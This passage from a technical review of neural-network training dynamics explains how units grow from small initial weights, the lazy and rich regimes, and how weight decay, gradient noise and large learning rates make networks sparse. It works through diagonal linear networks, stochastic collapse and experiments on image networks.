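| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.000005 |

With κ = 3 and the smaller start, B has grown only fivefold by the time A is active. A also takes about 670,000 units of time to become active, instead of 14.

The random starting weights also matter more when κ is larger. Doubling a starting norm of 0.000001 shortens the wait before a unit activates by 5% if κ = 2 and by half if κ = 3. A unit with a lower utility can therefore activate first because it started slightly larger. Kunin and colleagues prove that only for κ = 2 does the time spent turning become negligible relative to the wait as the starting norm shrinks to zero. For larger κ, turning and growth slow down by the same factor, so a unit's starting direction also affects when it activates.

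Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, prove the order in which units grow in one class of networks. Each unit multiplies three or more factors together, and the target is a sum of components that do not overlap. The random start sets a waiting time for each pair of a unit and a component. The pair with the shortest wait activates first, and its unit and component can no longer match with others. At each later step, the pair with the shortest wait activates among those whose unit and component are both unmatched. After each activation, the remaining pairs continue growing from where they were.

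In one of their examples, six units learn a target with four components. Four units each learn one component, and the other two stay tiny. If there are fewer units than components, the network may not learn the largest ones, because the random initial weights can matter more than component size. Modular addition fits this framework if the weights are complex numbers, with units competing for frequencies. Yarotsky and colleagues train on the full addition table, so their theorem describes the order of learning but doesn't cover test accuracy.

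### Diagonal linear networks

The simplest networks in which theorists can follow this process to the end, and compare the result with what generalises, are diagonal linear networks. Each unit receives only one of the inputs and has no activation function:

f(x) = u₁·w₁·x₁ + … + u_d·w_d·x_d

As in ordinary linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢ·wᵢ. This makes κ equal to 2, so during training, unlike in ordinary regression, a coefficient near zero grows in proportion to its size. A unit's maximum utility is half the steepness of the loss with respect to its coefficient, so the coefficient with the steepest slope tends to grow first.

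When there are more coefficients than training examples, many choices of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show that the size of the starting weights determines which of them training reaches. They write each coefficient as βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ² and start every pᵢ and qᵢ at the same value α, so that the network outputs zero at first. If gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimises

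α²·(q(β₁/α²) + … + q(β_d/α²)), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The function q is close to z²/4 near z = 0, and for large z it grows like |z|·ln|z|, only slightly faster than |z|. A large α makes all the arguments of q small, so training leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, the ℓ2 solution. A very small α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 solution, which tends to have many coefficients at zero.

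A single training example is enough to show the difference. Let the input be (1, 2) and the correct answer 2, so that any coefficients with β₁ + 2·β₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The formula gives these results:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

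The growth law explains the last row. Since the second input is twice as large as the first, the loss is twice as steep in β₂ as in β₁, so β₂ grows exponentially at twice the rate. By the time β₂ has almost fitted the example, β₁ has only reached about α, and almost no error remains to make it grow.

Whether the sparse solution generalises better depends on the target. Woodworth and colleagues consider targets in which only k of the d coefficients are nonzero. To generalise well, a network with very small initial weights needs on the order of k·ln(d) examples, while one with large initial weights needs on the order of d. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, that is roughly 90 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Both networks fit their training data perfectly. The preference for sparse solutions improves generalisation here because the target is also sparse. The argument gives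 no reason to expect the same benefit when all 10,000 coefficients matter about equally.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the entire course of training as α goes to zero, including the order in which coefficients activate. When the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and a few coefficients of clearly different sizes generate the answers, these coefficients activate one by one, from largest to smallest. Coefficient βᵢ activates after a time of about ln(1/α)/|βᵢ|, so reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles this time.

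With correlated inputs, an active unit can become dormant again. In an example by Pesme and Flammarion with two coefficients, training passes through these values:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2)

The first coefficient initially grows in the positive direction because its input partly substitutes for the second input. When the second coefficient activates, this substitution is no longer useful, and the first coefficient returns to zero. It later activates again with a negative sign. It cannot go directly from 0.2 to −0.2 because gradient flow keeps the difference between the squares of its two weights constant, and changing the sign of their product takes the weights back through their tiny starting values. The number of active units therefore does not necessarily rise at each step.

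Kunin and colleagues prove that, as α goes to zero, their algorithm produces the same sequence of activations as Pesme and Flammarion's. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result to more general starting weights and to deeper diagonal networks, where training minimises a modified version of the ℓ1 sum.

### Lazy and rich regimes

The top and bottom rows of the last table show two regimes of training. With α = 10, the weights behind β₂ go from 10 to about 10.02 and 9.98, a change of 0.2%. This is the lazy regime, in which units barely move from their starting weights. Because the changes are so small, the output is almost exactly a linear function of the weights, and the network only learns how to combine features already present at its random start. Woodworth and colleagues call this the kernel regime, after the kernel methods of statistics,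 which also use fixed features. With α = 0.01, one of the two weights grows about a hundredfold. This is the rich regime, in which units move far from their starting weights and the network learns new features.

The transition is gradual, and its extremes are hard to reach. To come close to the ℓ1 solution in a two-layer diagonal network, α may have to be exponentially small in the number of coefficients, but with three or more layers a polynomially small α is enough. Smaller starting weights also take longer to leave the saddle at zero, so networks that generalise better on sparse targets train more slowly. In the matrix models that Woodworth and colleagues study, a wider network needs smaller starting weights to reach the rich regime.

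Woodworth and colleagues also looked for the two regimes in ordinary ReLU networks by multiplying the standard random initial weights by α. A two-layer network with 5,000 units reached 100% training accuracy on MNIST at every scale. Its test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2, and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, which leaves the features unchanged, gave 2.7%. Learning features therefore improved the network's test error, but the experiment didn't measure sparsity, so it isn't evidence that the network relied on fewer units.

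There is reason to expect some of the theory to carry over to ReLU networks. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* points out that their learning splits into changes of direction and changes of magnitude, and that the magnitudes follow the same equations as a diagonal linear network. Grokking researchers have also used the theory. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) varies the starting scale to change the preference for sparse solutions. According to one account of grokking, tested in a later section, the delay comes from a late move from the lazy to the rich regime.

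### Where the theory stops

The growth law holds only while a unit is too small to affect the error, so it can't be used to infer much about networks whose weights start at ordinary sizes. In the experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, the standard starting weights (α = 1) put ReLU networks close to the edge of the lazy regime, far from the limit of vanishing weights. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves often lack visible steps. They suggest that many small steps may add up to a smooth curve, which would be hard to distinguish from a process without steps.

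Kunin and colleagues also have no general proof that their algorithm matches gradient flow. They prove it for diagonal linear networks and support it elsewhere with simulations and partial derivations. The parallel between ReLU and diagonal networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) does not supply the missing proof, because it leaves out how the directions of ReLU units change. The algorithm is also restricted to two-layer networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives how deeper networks leave a saddle, but its analysis applies only close to the saddle.

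Real training takes steps of finite size, usually on random batches. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, show that training still favours sparse solutions in this case, provided the steps meet certain conditions. According to *Mind the Drift* (2026), finite steps replace α with an effective starting scale that depends on the path training takes, so two runs with the same starting weights can differ in how strongly they favour sparse solutions.

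The theory mainly explains why some units grow from near zero and others do not. Its most important limitation for sparsification is that it gives no general reason for a unit that starts large to shrink. If such a unit has no correlation with the remaining error, the loss has zero gradient in its weights, and gradient flow leaves them unchanged. Even a unit whose output does harm may keep a large norm, because gradient flow keeps |uᵢ|² − |wᵢ|² constant for a ReLU unit. If the outgoing weight uᵢ starts at 1 and the incoming weights wᵢ have length 0.5, this difference is 0.75, and the unit's norm can never fall below √0.75, or about 0.87. The unit can still lose its influence if its incoming weights go to zero, but this can't be seen from its norm. Under gradient flow, a large unit's norm can fall close to zero only if its incoming and outgoing weights start at nearly equal lengths. The norms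 of other large units can vanish only if something besides the loss gradient, such as weight decay, acts on the weights.

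## How weight decay shrinks unused units

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so it can shrink large units that the loss gradient alone leaves in place. A unit's influence is a product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and penalising the squares of two factors works like penalising the absolute value of their product. Weight decay can therefore remove some units almost entirely instead of making them all slightly smaller.

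### From squares to absolute values

With plain SGD, weight decay is the same as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, because the slope of (λ/2)·θ² is λθ.

With weight decay of strength λ, training a model with a single weight w and a target b minimises ½(b − w)² + (λ/2)w². The minimum is at w = b/(1 + λ), which, for nonzero b, is closer to zero than b but not zero. This is because the gradient of the penalty, λw, vanishes as w approaches zero, while the gradient of the squared error approaches −b.

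The result changes if a product uv takes the place of w. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, and it equals 2|uv| only when u and v have the same size. For example, the factors 1 and 0.25 give a product of 0.25 and a sum of squares of 1.06, while 0.5 and 0.5 give the same product and a sum of only 0.5. The loss depends only on the product, so a minimum must have factors of equal size. Minimising

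½(b − uv)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²)

is therefore the same as minimising ½(b − c)² + λ|c|, where c = uv. For positive c, the slope of this expression is c − b + λ, which is zero at c = b − λ. If b is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every positive c, and the minimum is at zero. For positive b, this gives

uv = max(0, b − λ)

With λ = 0.1, the two models give these results:

| Target b | Single weight w | Product uv |
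|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |

The absolute-value penalty pushes the product towards zero with the same strength λ however small the product is, so the product becomes zero if its target is weaker than λ. Statisticians call regression with this penalty the lasso. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same equivalence for diagonal linear networks. Without weight decay, training these networks tends to produce sparse solutions only if the weights start small, but weight decay removes this condition because it builds the sparsity penalty into the objective.

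### When a whole unit survives

Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its constant bᵢ while halving its outgoing weights leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. The argument about u and v therefore applies to the lengths of the two sets of weights. *PathProx* (2022) states that training with weight decay is equivalent to minimising the loss with a penalty on |wᵢ|·|uᵢ| for each unit.

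If every unit is rescaled so that |wᵢ| = 1, its penalty becomes λ|uᵢ|, which uses the length of the outgoing weight vector instead of the squared length. This is a group lasso, which keeps or removes weights in groups. A vector's length has a kink only where all its entries are zero, so the penalty can set all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero together, but it does not push only some of them to zero. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity" of weight decay.

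Adding decay to the growth law for a small ReLU unit shows which units survive:

rate of growth of ρ = η·(2·Ū − λ)·ρ

Here ρ is the unit's norm and Ū is its utility at norm 1. A small unit grows if 2·Ū exceeds λ and shrinks otherwise. In the example with u and v, 2·Ū equals b, so the condition is the same as before. As a unit grows, it reduces the error that makes it useful, and it stops growing when the remaining pull equals λ. This is why the surviving products in the table fall short of their targets by exactly 0.1.

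A unit can fail the condition because it fires on no training input, because its output is unrelated to the remaining error, or because other units already reduce the same error. Even a unit that would reduce the loss a little disappears if that reduction is smaller than the penalty.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive the corresponding equations for two-layer ReLU networks of any starting size. Under the loss gradient alone, the difference |uᵢ|² − |wᵢ|² stays constant, which sets a lower limit on the norm and keeps some large units from shrinking. The paper also shows that weight decay makes this difference shrink exponentially, at twice the rate at which it shrinks the weights, so the lower limit falls towards zero too.

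### Why removal comes late

If the loss gradient for a unit's weights is zero, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.999, and the unit's norm halves in about 693 steps. Its potential contribution to the output, which is proportional to the square of the norm, halves in about 346 steps. Shrinking the norm to 1% takes about 4,600 steps, and ten times as many if λ is ten times smaller. Slightly useful units shrink more slowly. In the example with b = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, once the product is close to zero, the weights shrink at half the rate of a unit with no gradient.

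The time needed to fit the training data, by contrast, depends on the slope of the loss and hardly on λ. With weak decay, a network can therefore fit its data long before its unused units have shrunk. Xu and colleagues observed this in a network with one input and 200 units, trained with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 on four examples of a function that two ReLU units can represent exactly. The training error reached its minimum at step 447, when decay alone would have reduced a weight by only 4%. The units' contributions levelled off near step 16,000, when decay alone would have reduced a weight by 80%. The test error also fell late, as in grokking.

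Xu and colleagues attribute the long middle period to the small error that remains after fitting. At first this error is so small that no unit's usefulness outweighs decay, so all units shrink at roughly the same rate. The network's output shrinks with them, which increases the error and its correlation with the units that could reduce it. Units stop shrinking if their correlation with the error becomes large enough to balance decay. Meanwhile, units turn towards the directions in which the correlation is strongest. Xu and colleagues prove parts of this account under certain assumptions, for example that each unit keeps firing on the same training inputs.

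The units that fired on at least one training input gathered into two main directions and a much weaker third, each shared by several units, so the network ended with more than two active units. Xu and colleagues call this alignment "condensation". The units silent on all four inputs kept their scattered directions and shrank. Units with the same direction act as one, so the function became simple, but deleting one of them would still change the output. Counting units by norm alone would therefore overstate how many different features the network used. In three further experiments, the networks settled on more directions than the target function needed.

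Shrinking a unit can improve test performance only if the unit affects the output on test inputs. A unit that is inactive on the training inputs may still be active on other inputs, where it adds an arbitrary contribution that training never corrected. As weight decay shrinks this contribution, test error can fall while training error stays the same. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) states more generally that, among slow changes that leave the training outputs unchanged, only those that alter outputs on other inputs contribute to the late fall in test error.

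Some direct evidence indicates that units become inactive late in training. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physics model of magnetism, reports that a substantial fraction of units became inactive during grokking, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the percentage of inactive units fell rapidly during memorisation and rose afterwards, and that the rise began earlier with stronger weight decay. These observations fit the predicted timing, but the units may have become inactive as a side effect of whatever improved test accuracy.

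### Smaller weights without fewer units

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove for a broad class of losses that training has two phases when the weight decay strength λ is very small. Training first follows the path it would take without decay, until it reaches a set of points where the loss gradient is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along this set towards a smaller total weight norm. They attribute the late improvement in generalisation seen in grokking to this reduction in norm, whether or not it makes the network sparse.

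*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example in which weight decay leads away from sparsity, and this makes the model generalise. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ has to learn to add three numbers from the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example. The model quickly reaches such a solution, and weight decay then slowly moves it to (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. The sparse solution (3, 0, 0) also fits the example but fails on almost every other sum. With a single weight per input, weight decay favours (1, 1, 1) because its sum of squares is 3, compared with 9 for (3, 0, 0).

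Experiments on modular arithmetic also suggest that the total norm matters. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that the time to grokking depended on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay λ, as expected if decay controls the timing. At λ = 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed this time sevenfold, but the weight norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. This norm was higher with weaker decay, at about 55 for λ = 1 and 63 for λ = 0.3. These results cannot distinguish sparsification from general shrinkage, because the total norm can fall when a few units vanish or when all of them shrink a little. Explanations based on circuit efficiency, in which decay favours the circuit that needs the smallest weights to produce a given output, cannot distinguish them either.

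### Products of three or more factors

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, extend the argument to products of D factors. The average of the squares of D numbers is at least the size of their product raised to the power 2/D, with equality only if all the numbers have the same size. A penalty of λ times the average square therefore acts as

λ·|c|^(2/D)

where c is the product. For D = 2, this is the lasso again. For larger D, the penalty rises more steeply near zero and flattens out further away, so it removes weak coefficients more readily and shrinks strong ones less. With λ = 0.1 and D = 3, the earlier target of 1.0 becomes 0.93 instead of 0.9. The best solution is zero for any target below about 0.26, whereas with D = 2 the limit is 0.1. In the addition example, (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) incur the same penalty if each coefficient is a product of two weights.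 With three factors, the sparse solution has the lower one, 2.08·λ compared with 3·λ.

Kolb and colleagues turn this into a training method. They replace each weight in a network with a product of two to four factors, train the factors using SGD with an L2 penalty, and multiply them together at the end. They prove that the factorized problem has the same minima as training the original network with a penalty on |c|^(2/D), where c is a weight and D is the number of factors. A weight whose factors are all exactly zero stays at zero, because each factor's loss gradient is multiplied by the other factors. In practice the factors only get close to zero, so the final step sets any weight with magnitude below about 10⁻⁷ to zero.

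The method can remove most of a network. The table shows the factor by which the number of weights fell in the sparsest network whose test accuracy was within five percentage points of the original's. The last column shows the same factor for the best of three established pruning methods, which remove weights by other criteria.

| Network and data | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | Best pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
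| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

Using more than four factors made training unstable without increasing sparsity. The networks also needed a large learning rate to become sparse. With a small one, a LeNet-300-100 with D = 4 stayed dense, although it generalised as well as a network that had lost 99.4% of its weights.

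A network can also become sparse without generalising, as a ResNet-18 did when Kolb and colleagues kept its learning rate high throughout training. When they lowered the rate in steps, the network became sparse while the rate was high and generalised once the rate was low. Stronger regularisation made the network sparser and delayed generalisation for longer, which reminded Kolb and colleagues of grokking.

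These results concern individual weights and rely on extra factors that most networks do not contain. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) applies the same idea to whole units or filters, and with D = 2 it recovers the group lasso. Longer products also arise without added factors in networks made of parallel subnetworks. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that if each subnetwork has L layers, ordinary weight decay penalises whole subnetworks with an exponent of 2/L.

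### The smallest penalty and the fewest units

In an ordinary two-layer network, where each unit corresponds to D = 2, the smallest penalty does not guarantee the fewest units. Suppose that a network with one input has to fit the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Each of these functions does so:

- one unit: 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)
- two units: ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)
- three units: 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 2)

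Every unit bends the function at one point. If the penalty leaves out the constants bᵢ, as is common, each unit adds λ times the change in slope at its bend. The slope rises from 0 to 2 in all three functions, so they have the same penalty, and one could add more units in the same way without raising it. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) note in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* that the solutions with the smallest penalty always include one with the fewest units, but generally also include others with arbitrarily many.

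Two changes to the penalty break the tie. One is to include the constants, which multiplies the cost of a bend at position x by √(1 + x²). According to *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023), this makes the best function unique for networks with one input and favours functions with few bends. The other is to raise each unit's cost to a power p below 1. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for small enough p, the solution with the smallest penalty is also one of the sparsest. For networks with several inputs, they measure sparsity by the number of nonzero incoming weights and constants and not by the number of units. In the example, both changes favour the single unit:

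| Units | Constants left out | Constants included | Power p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.61 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.65 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.63 | 2.26 |

The difference is small when the penalty includes the constants, and gradient descent may not find the best solution anyway. *PathProx* observes that ordinary training with weight decay rarely produces the sparse solutions that theory shows exist. It proposes an algorithm that can set a unit to exactly zero in one step.

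### AdamW and normalisation layers

Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty in plain SGD but not in Adam, which rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) introduced AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, and proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces this decay in adaptive optimisers.

The difference is large for a unit that no longer receives a gradient from the loss. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the only remaining gradient is the penalty's, λθ. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps are about as large as the learning rate, almost regardless of λ. Once earlier, larger gradients have dropped out of the average, a weight of 0.1 can come close to zero within a few hundred steps at η = 0.001. At the same learning rate, AdamW with λ = 0.01 needs about 69,000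 steps to halve that weight. This helps explain why Mehta and colleagues found more inactive filters when they combined Adam with L2 regularisation than with weight decay.

AdamW may also lack the threshold that removes weakly useful units. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) show that if AdamW converges when training on all the data at every step, the result satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the original loss, subject to no weight being larger than 1/λ in size. In the example with b = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and factors of about 0.22 fit the target perfectly. The product that SGD would reduce to zero can therefore survive under AdamW, although weights with no gradient at all still decay. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) points out that a proof of convergence is missing, and training on random batches may behave differently.

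Normalisation layers also weaken the argument. With batch normalisation, multiplying a filter's incoming weights by ten leaves its output unchanged, so small weights no longer imply a small influence. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) concludes that the L2 penalty then has no regularising effect and instead changes the effective learning rate, because the direction of a shorter weight vector changes faster. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) finds that this learning-rate effect accounts for nearly all of the benefit of weight decay to generalisation in such networks.

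In a network with batch normalisation, a filter can still vanish if its learned scale γ and constant β both approach zero, whatever the norm of its incoming weights. That norm would therefore be the wrong measure of sparsification in such a network.

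## How gradient noise and large steps switch units off

Even without weight decay, stochastic gradient descent can shrink a unit's weights almost to zero, because the noise from random batches tends to shrink weights that are already close to zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) describes this effect and connects it with better generalisation. Large steps strengthen the effect, and a single large step can also switch off a ReLU unit without making its weights small.

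### Weights that no batch can change

Suppose a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to each outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero if the activation function returns 0 for an input of 0. The gradients with respect to the incoming weights and bias are also zero, because the outgoing weights are zero. This holds for every training example, so no batch can move the unit, whatever the learning rate. ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh all return 0 at zero, but the sigmoid returns 0.5, so its outgoing weights can still change.

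Chen and colleagues call such a region of weights an invariant set, meaning that SGD cannot leave it once inside. Another invariant set is the region where two units in the same layer have identical weights and constants. These units receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one unit. A layer can therefore lose distinct units even if none of its weights approaches zero.

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly in an invariant set, so sparsification depends on whether training moves the weights towards one. Without noise or weight decay, a small unit grows if doing so would reduce the remaining error, but enough noise can make the same unit shrink.

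### Noise that fades near zero

The noise in a unit's updates comes from differences between the gradients on different examples. These gradients are all zero when the unit's weights are zero, so the noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the weights' distance from zero. A decrease then has more effect than an equal percentage increase. If a weight is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50%, its average stays the same, but one increase and one decrease leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value.

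The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

dθ = μ·θ·dt + ζ·θ·dB

Here θ is a positive weight, μ is the drift, ζ is the volatility, and dB is a random increment with average zero and variance dt. The average of θ grows at the rate μ, but its logarithm drifts at μ − ζ²/2. With μ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the logarithm drifts at −0.025, so the typical path shrinks although the average grows. By time 100, the average is about 22,000 times the starting value, but the median has fallen to 8% of the starting value. Only 31% of paths are above their starting value by then, and only 6% by time 1,000. The average is high because a few paths reach enormous values. In a network, the loss would stop a weight from growing that large.

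For a single weight with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that zero attracts the weight if

L″(0) + ½·D″(0) > 0

and does not attract it if the sum is negative. L″(0) is the curvature of the training loss at zero. D is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time, and D″(0) is its curvature. Near zero, μ equals −L″(0) and ζ² equals D″(0), so the sum in the example is −0.1 + 0.125 = 0.025. The negative curvature of the loss means that zero is a local maximum. The weight collapses to zero even though moving away would lower the training loss.

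D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size would reduce D″(0) from 0.25 to 0.125. The sum would then be −0.0375, and zero would no longer attract the weight.

Chen and colleagues also analyse a network with one unit, trained on answers with random noise of standard deviation ζ. Its output is u·σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth activation function with positive slope σ′(0) at zero. The unit collapses if

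½·σ′(0)·η·ζ² > |sum of x·y| / (sum of x²)

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin, which measures the signal in the data. Noise thus sets a threshold that a unit's usefulness must exceed, much as weight decay does. The theorem does not cover the ReLU because it is not smooth at zero. For networks with many weights, Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees collapse, though collapse may also occur without it. Their proofs use a continuous-time approximation of SGD.

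### Vanishing and duplicate units in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapsed units in VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU with the GELU because the ReLU has an extra symmetry that may create larger invariant sets. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. To find duplicates, they compared the weight vectors a and b of each pair of units:

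distance = 2·|a − b|² / (|a|² + |b|²)

Identical vectors have a distance of 0, and long, unrelated vectors of similar length have a distance of about 2. The researchers grouped units within 0.1 of each other. Because the formula squares the difference, two units of equal norm can differ by up to 32% of that norm and still be grouped. The independent units are those left after removing the vanished units and merging the duplicates. The independent-unit count is based only on the weights, so it doesn't test whether the predictions stay the same, as the active-unit count does.

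After VGG-16 had trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and ResNet-18 for a million steps at 0.02, some layers showed little collapse, while others had large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates generally left a smaller share of independent units. In VGG-16, that share dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of filters doubles from 256 to 512. This fits the idea that the surplus filters collapse. Chen and colleagues report vanished and duplicate units as one share, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

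In theory, smaller batches should have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but the share of independent units changed with batch size in a complicated way. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled without replacement and randomly altered the training images.

Weight decay makes the learning-rate results harder to interpret. All the runs used a decay of 0.0005. Over 100,000 steps, this shrinks a weight that has no loss gradient to 0.7% of its starting value at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 61% at 0.01. The runs also used momentum, which speeds up this shrinkage by carrying part of each step over into the next. A higher learning rate would therefore produce more vanished units through weight decay alone. Xu and colleagues found that weight decay can also align units, so it may have contributed to the duplicates.

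In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and gave a random share of each batch incorrect labels. More incorrect labels led to fewer independent units. This is better evidence that noise has an effect, although incorrect labels also weaken the signal that keeps units useful.

### A linear teacher and its student

To study how collapse affects generalisation, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network, the student, on answers from another linear network, the teacher. A linear network's function is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength (its singular value). The teacher had 64 inputs and 64 outputs but only eight directions, with strengths from 0.5 to 1. The researchers generated 1,024 examples and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the answers. The noise creates weak directions in the data that the teacher does not have, and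 a student that learns them overfits.

Under simplifying assumptions, the student learns each direction independently. If a direction has strength s in the data, then the logarithm of the student's own strength in that direction, while still small, drifts at

2·s − η·ζ²

where ζ is now the size of the gradient noise. The student therefore never learns directions with s below η·ζ²/2. With η·ζ² = 0.6, for example, a direction with s = 0.8 grows at a rate of 1.0 and the student learns it. A direction with s = 0.2 shrinks at a rate of 0.2, and after 100 units of time it is typically at e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of its starting strength.

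Collapse may also explain why continuing at a high learning rate after the loss has stopped falling can help. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduces η·ζ² to 0.06, so the direction with s = 0.2 now grows at a rate of 0.34. It takes about 59 units of time to return to its starting strength. If training ends before then, the student has learned only the stronger directions.

In the simulation, after a short warm-up, the student trained for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3.0 and then 10,000 at 0.3. Averaged over 256 runs, students trained with more noise had a lower test loss. This benefit depends on the weak directions being mostly noise. If the teacher had also contained some genuine directions below the threshold, the student would have lost those too. As in other linear networks, the student can lose a direction without losing a unit.

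Chen and colleagues conjecture that when this model is trained with noise, the student's average strength in each direction changes as it would in noise-free training with weight decay, using an L2 penalty of strength λ = η·ζ²/2.

They also tested the explanation by training VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1, then lowering it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. They averaged the results over eight runs. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but networks that stayed at the high rate for longer reached a higher final test accuracy. Those networks also had fewer independent units when the rate dropped. This matches the prediction, but they also underwent more weight decay, so the experiment does not show that collapse caused the improvement.

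Later work suggests that gradient noise matters less when a network never sees the same example twice. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied this case with small starting weights. The networks still learned the strongest directions first, as they do without gradient noise, and the noise mainly changed how long each direction took. In their theory, each direction ends at exactly the teacher's strength if the answers contain no noise, and fluctuates close to it if they do. The result for noisy answers assumes a small learning rate, at which the threshold for collapse is also low, so it does not contradict Chen and colleagues.

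Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on convolutional networks and transformers trained on fresh data. Networks that switched from high to low noise during training reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

### Large steps and persistent noise

The noise from random batches normally fades as a network fits its data, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues argue that large steps can sustain the noise (*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, 2022). If the loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, each step with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. With ηh = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so the weight lands further away on the other side of the minimum each time and diverges. A network's loss has varying curvature, however, and the weights can keep jumping between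 the two sides of a valley at about the same height.

The training loss then stays roughly constant, and the errors and noise stay large. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise meanwhile shrinks parts of the network not needed to fit the data. When the learning rate later falls, the network fits the data with the parts that remain.

They measured the average percentage of a layer's outputs that are nonzero and distinct, counting units as one if their outputs have a correlation of at least 0.95. A lower percentage means a sparser network. In the last block of DenseNet-100, a convolutional network, the percentage was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones in the simpler of two training set-ups. Keeping the steps large for longer made the network sparser and reduced the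 test error further. These runs used no weight decay, so they are clearer evidence that step size has an effect than the runs of Chen and colleagues.

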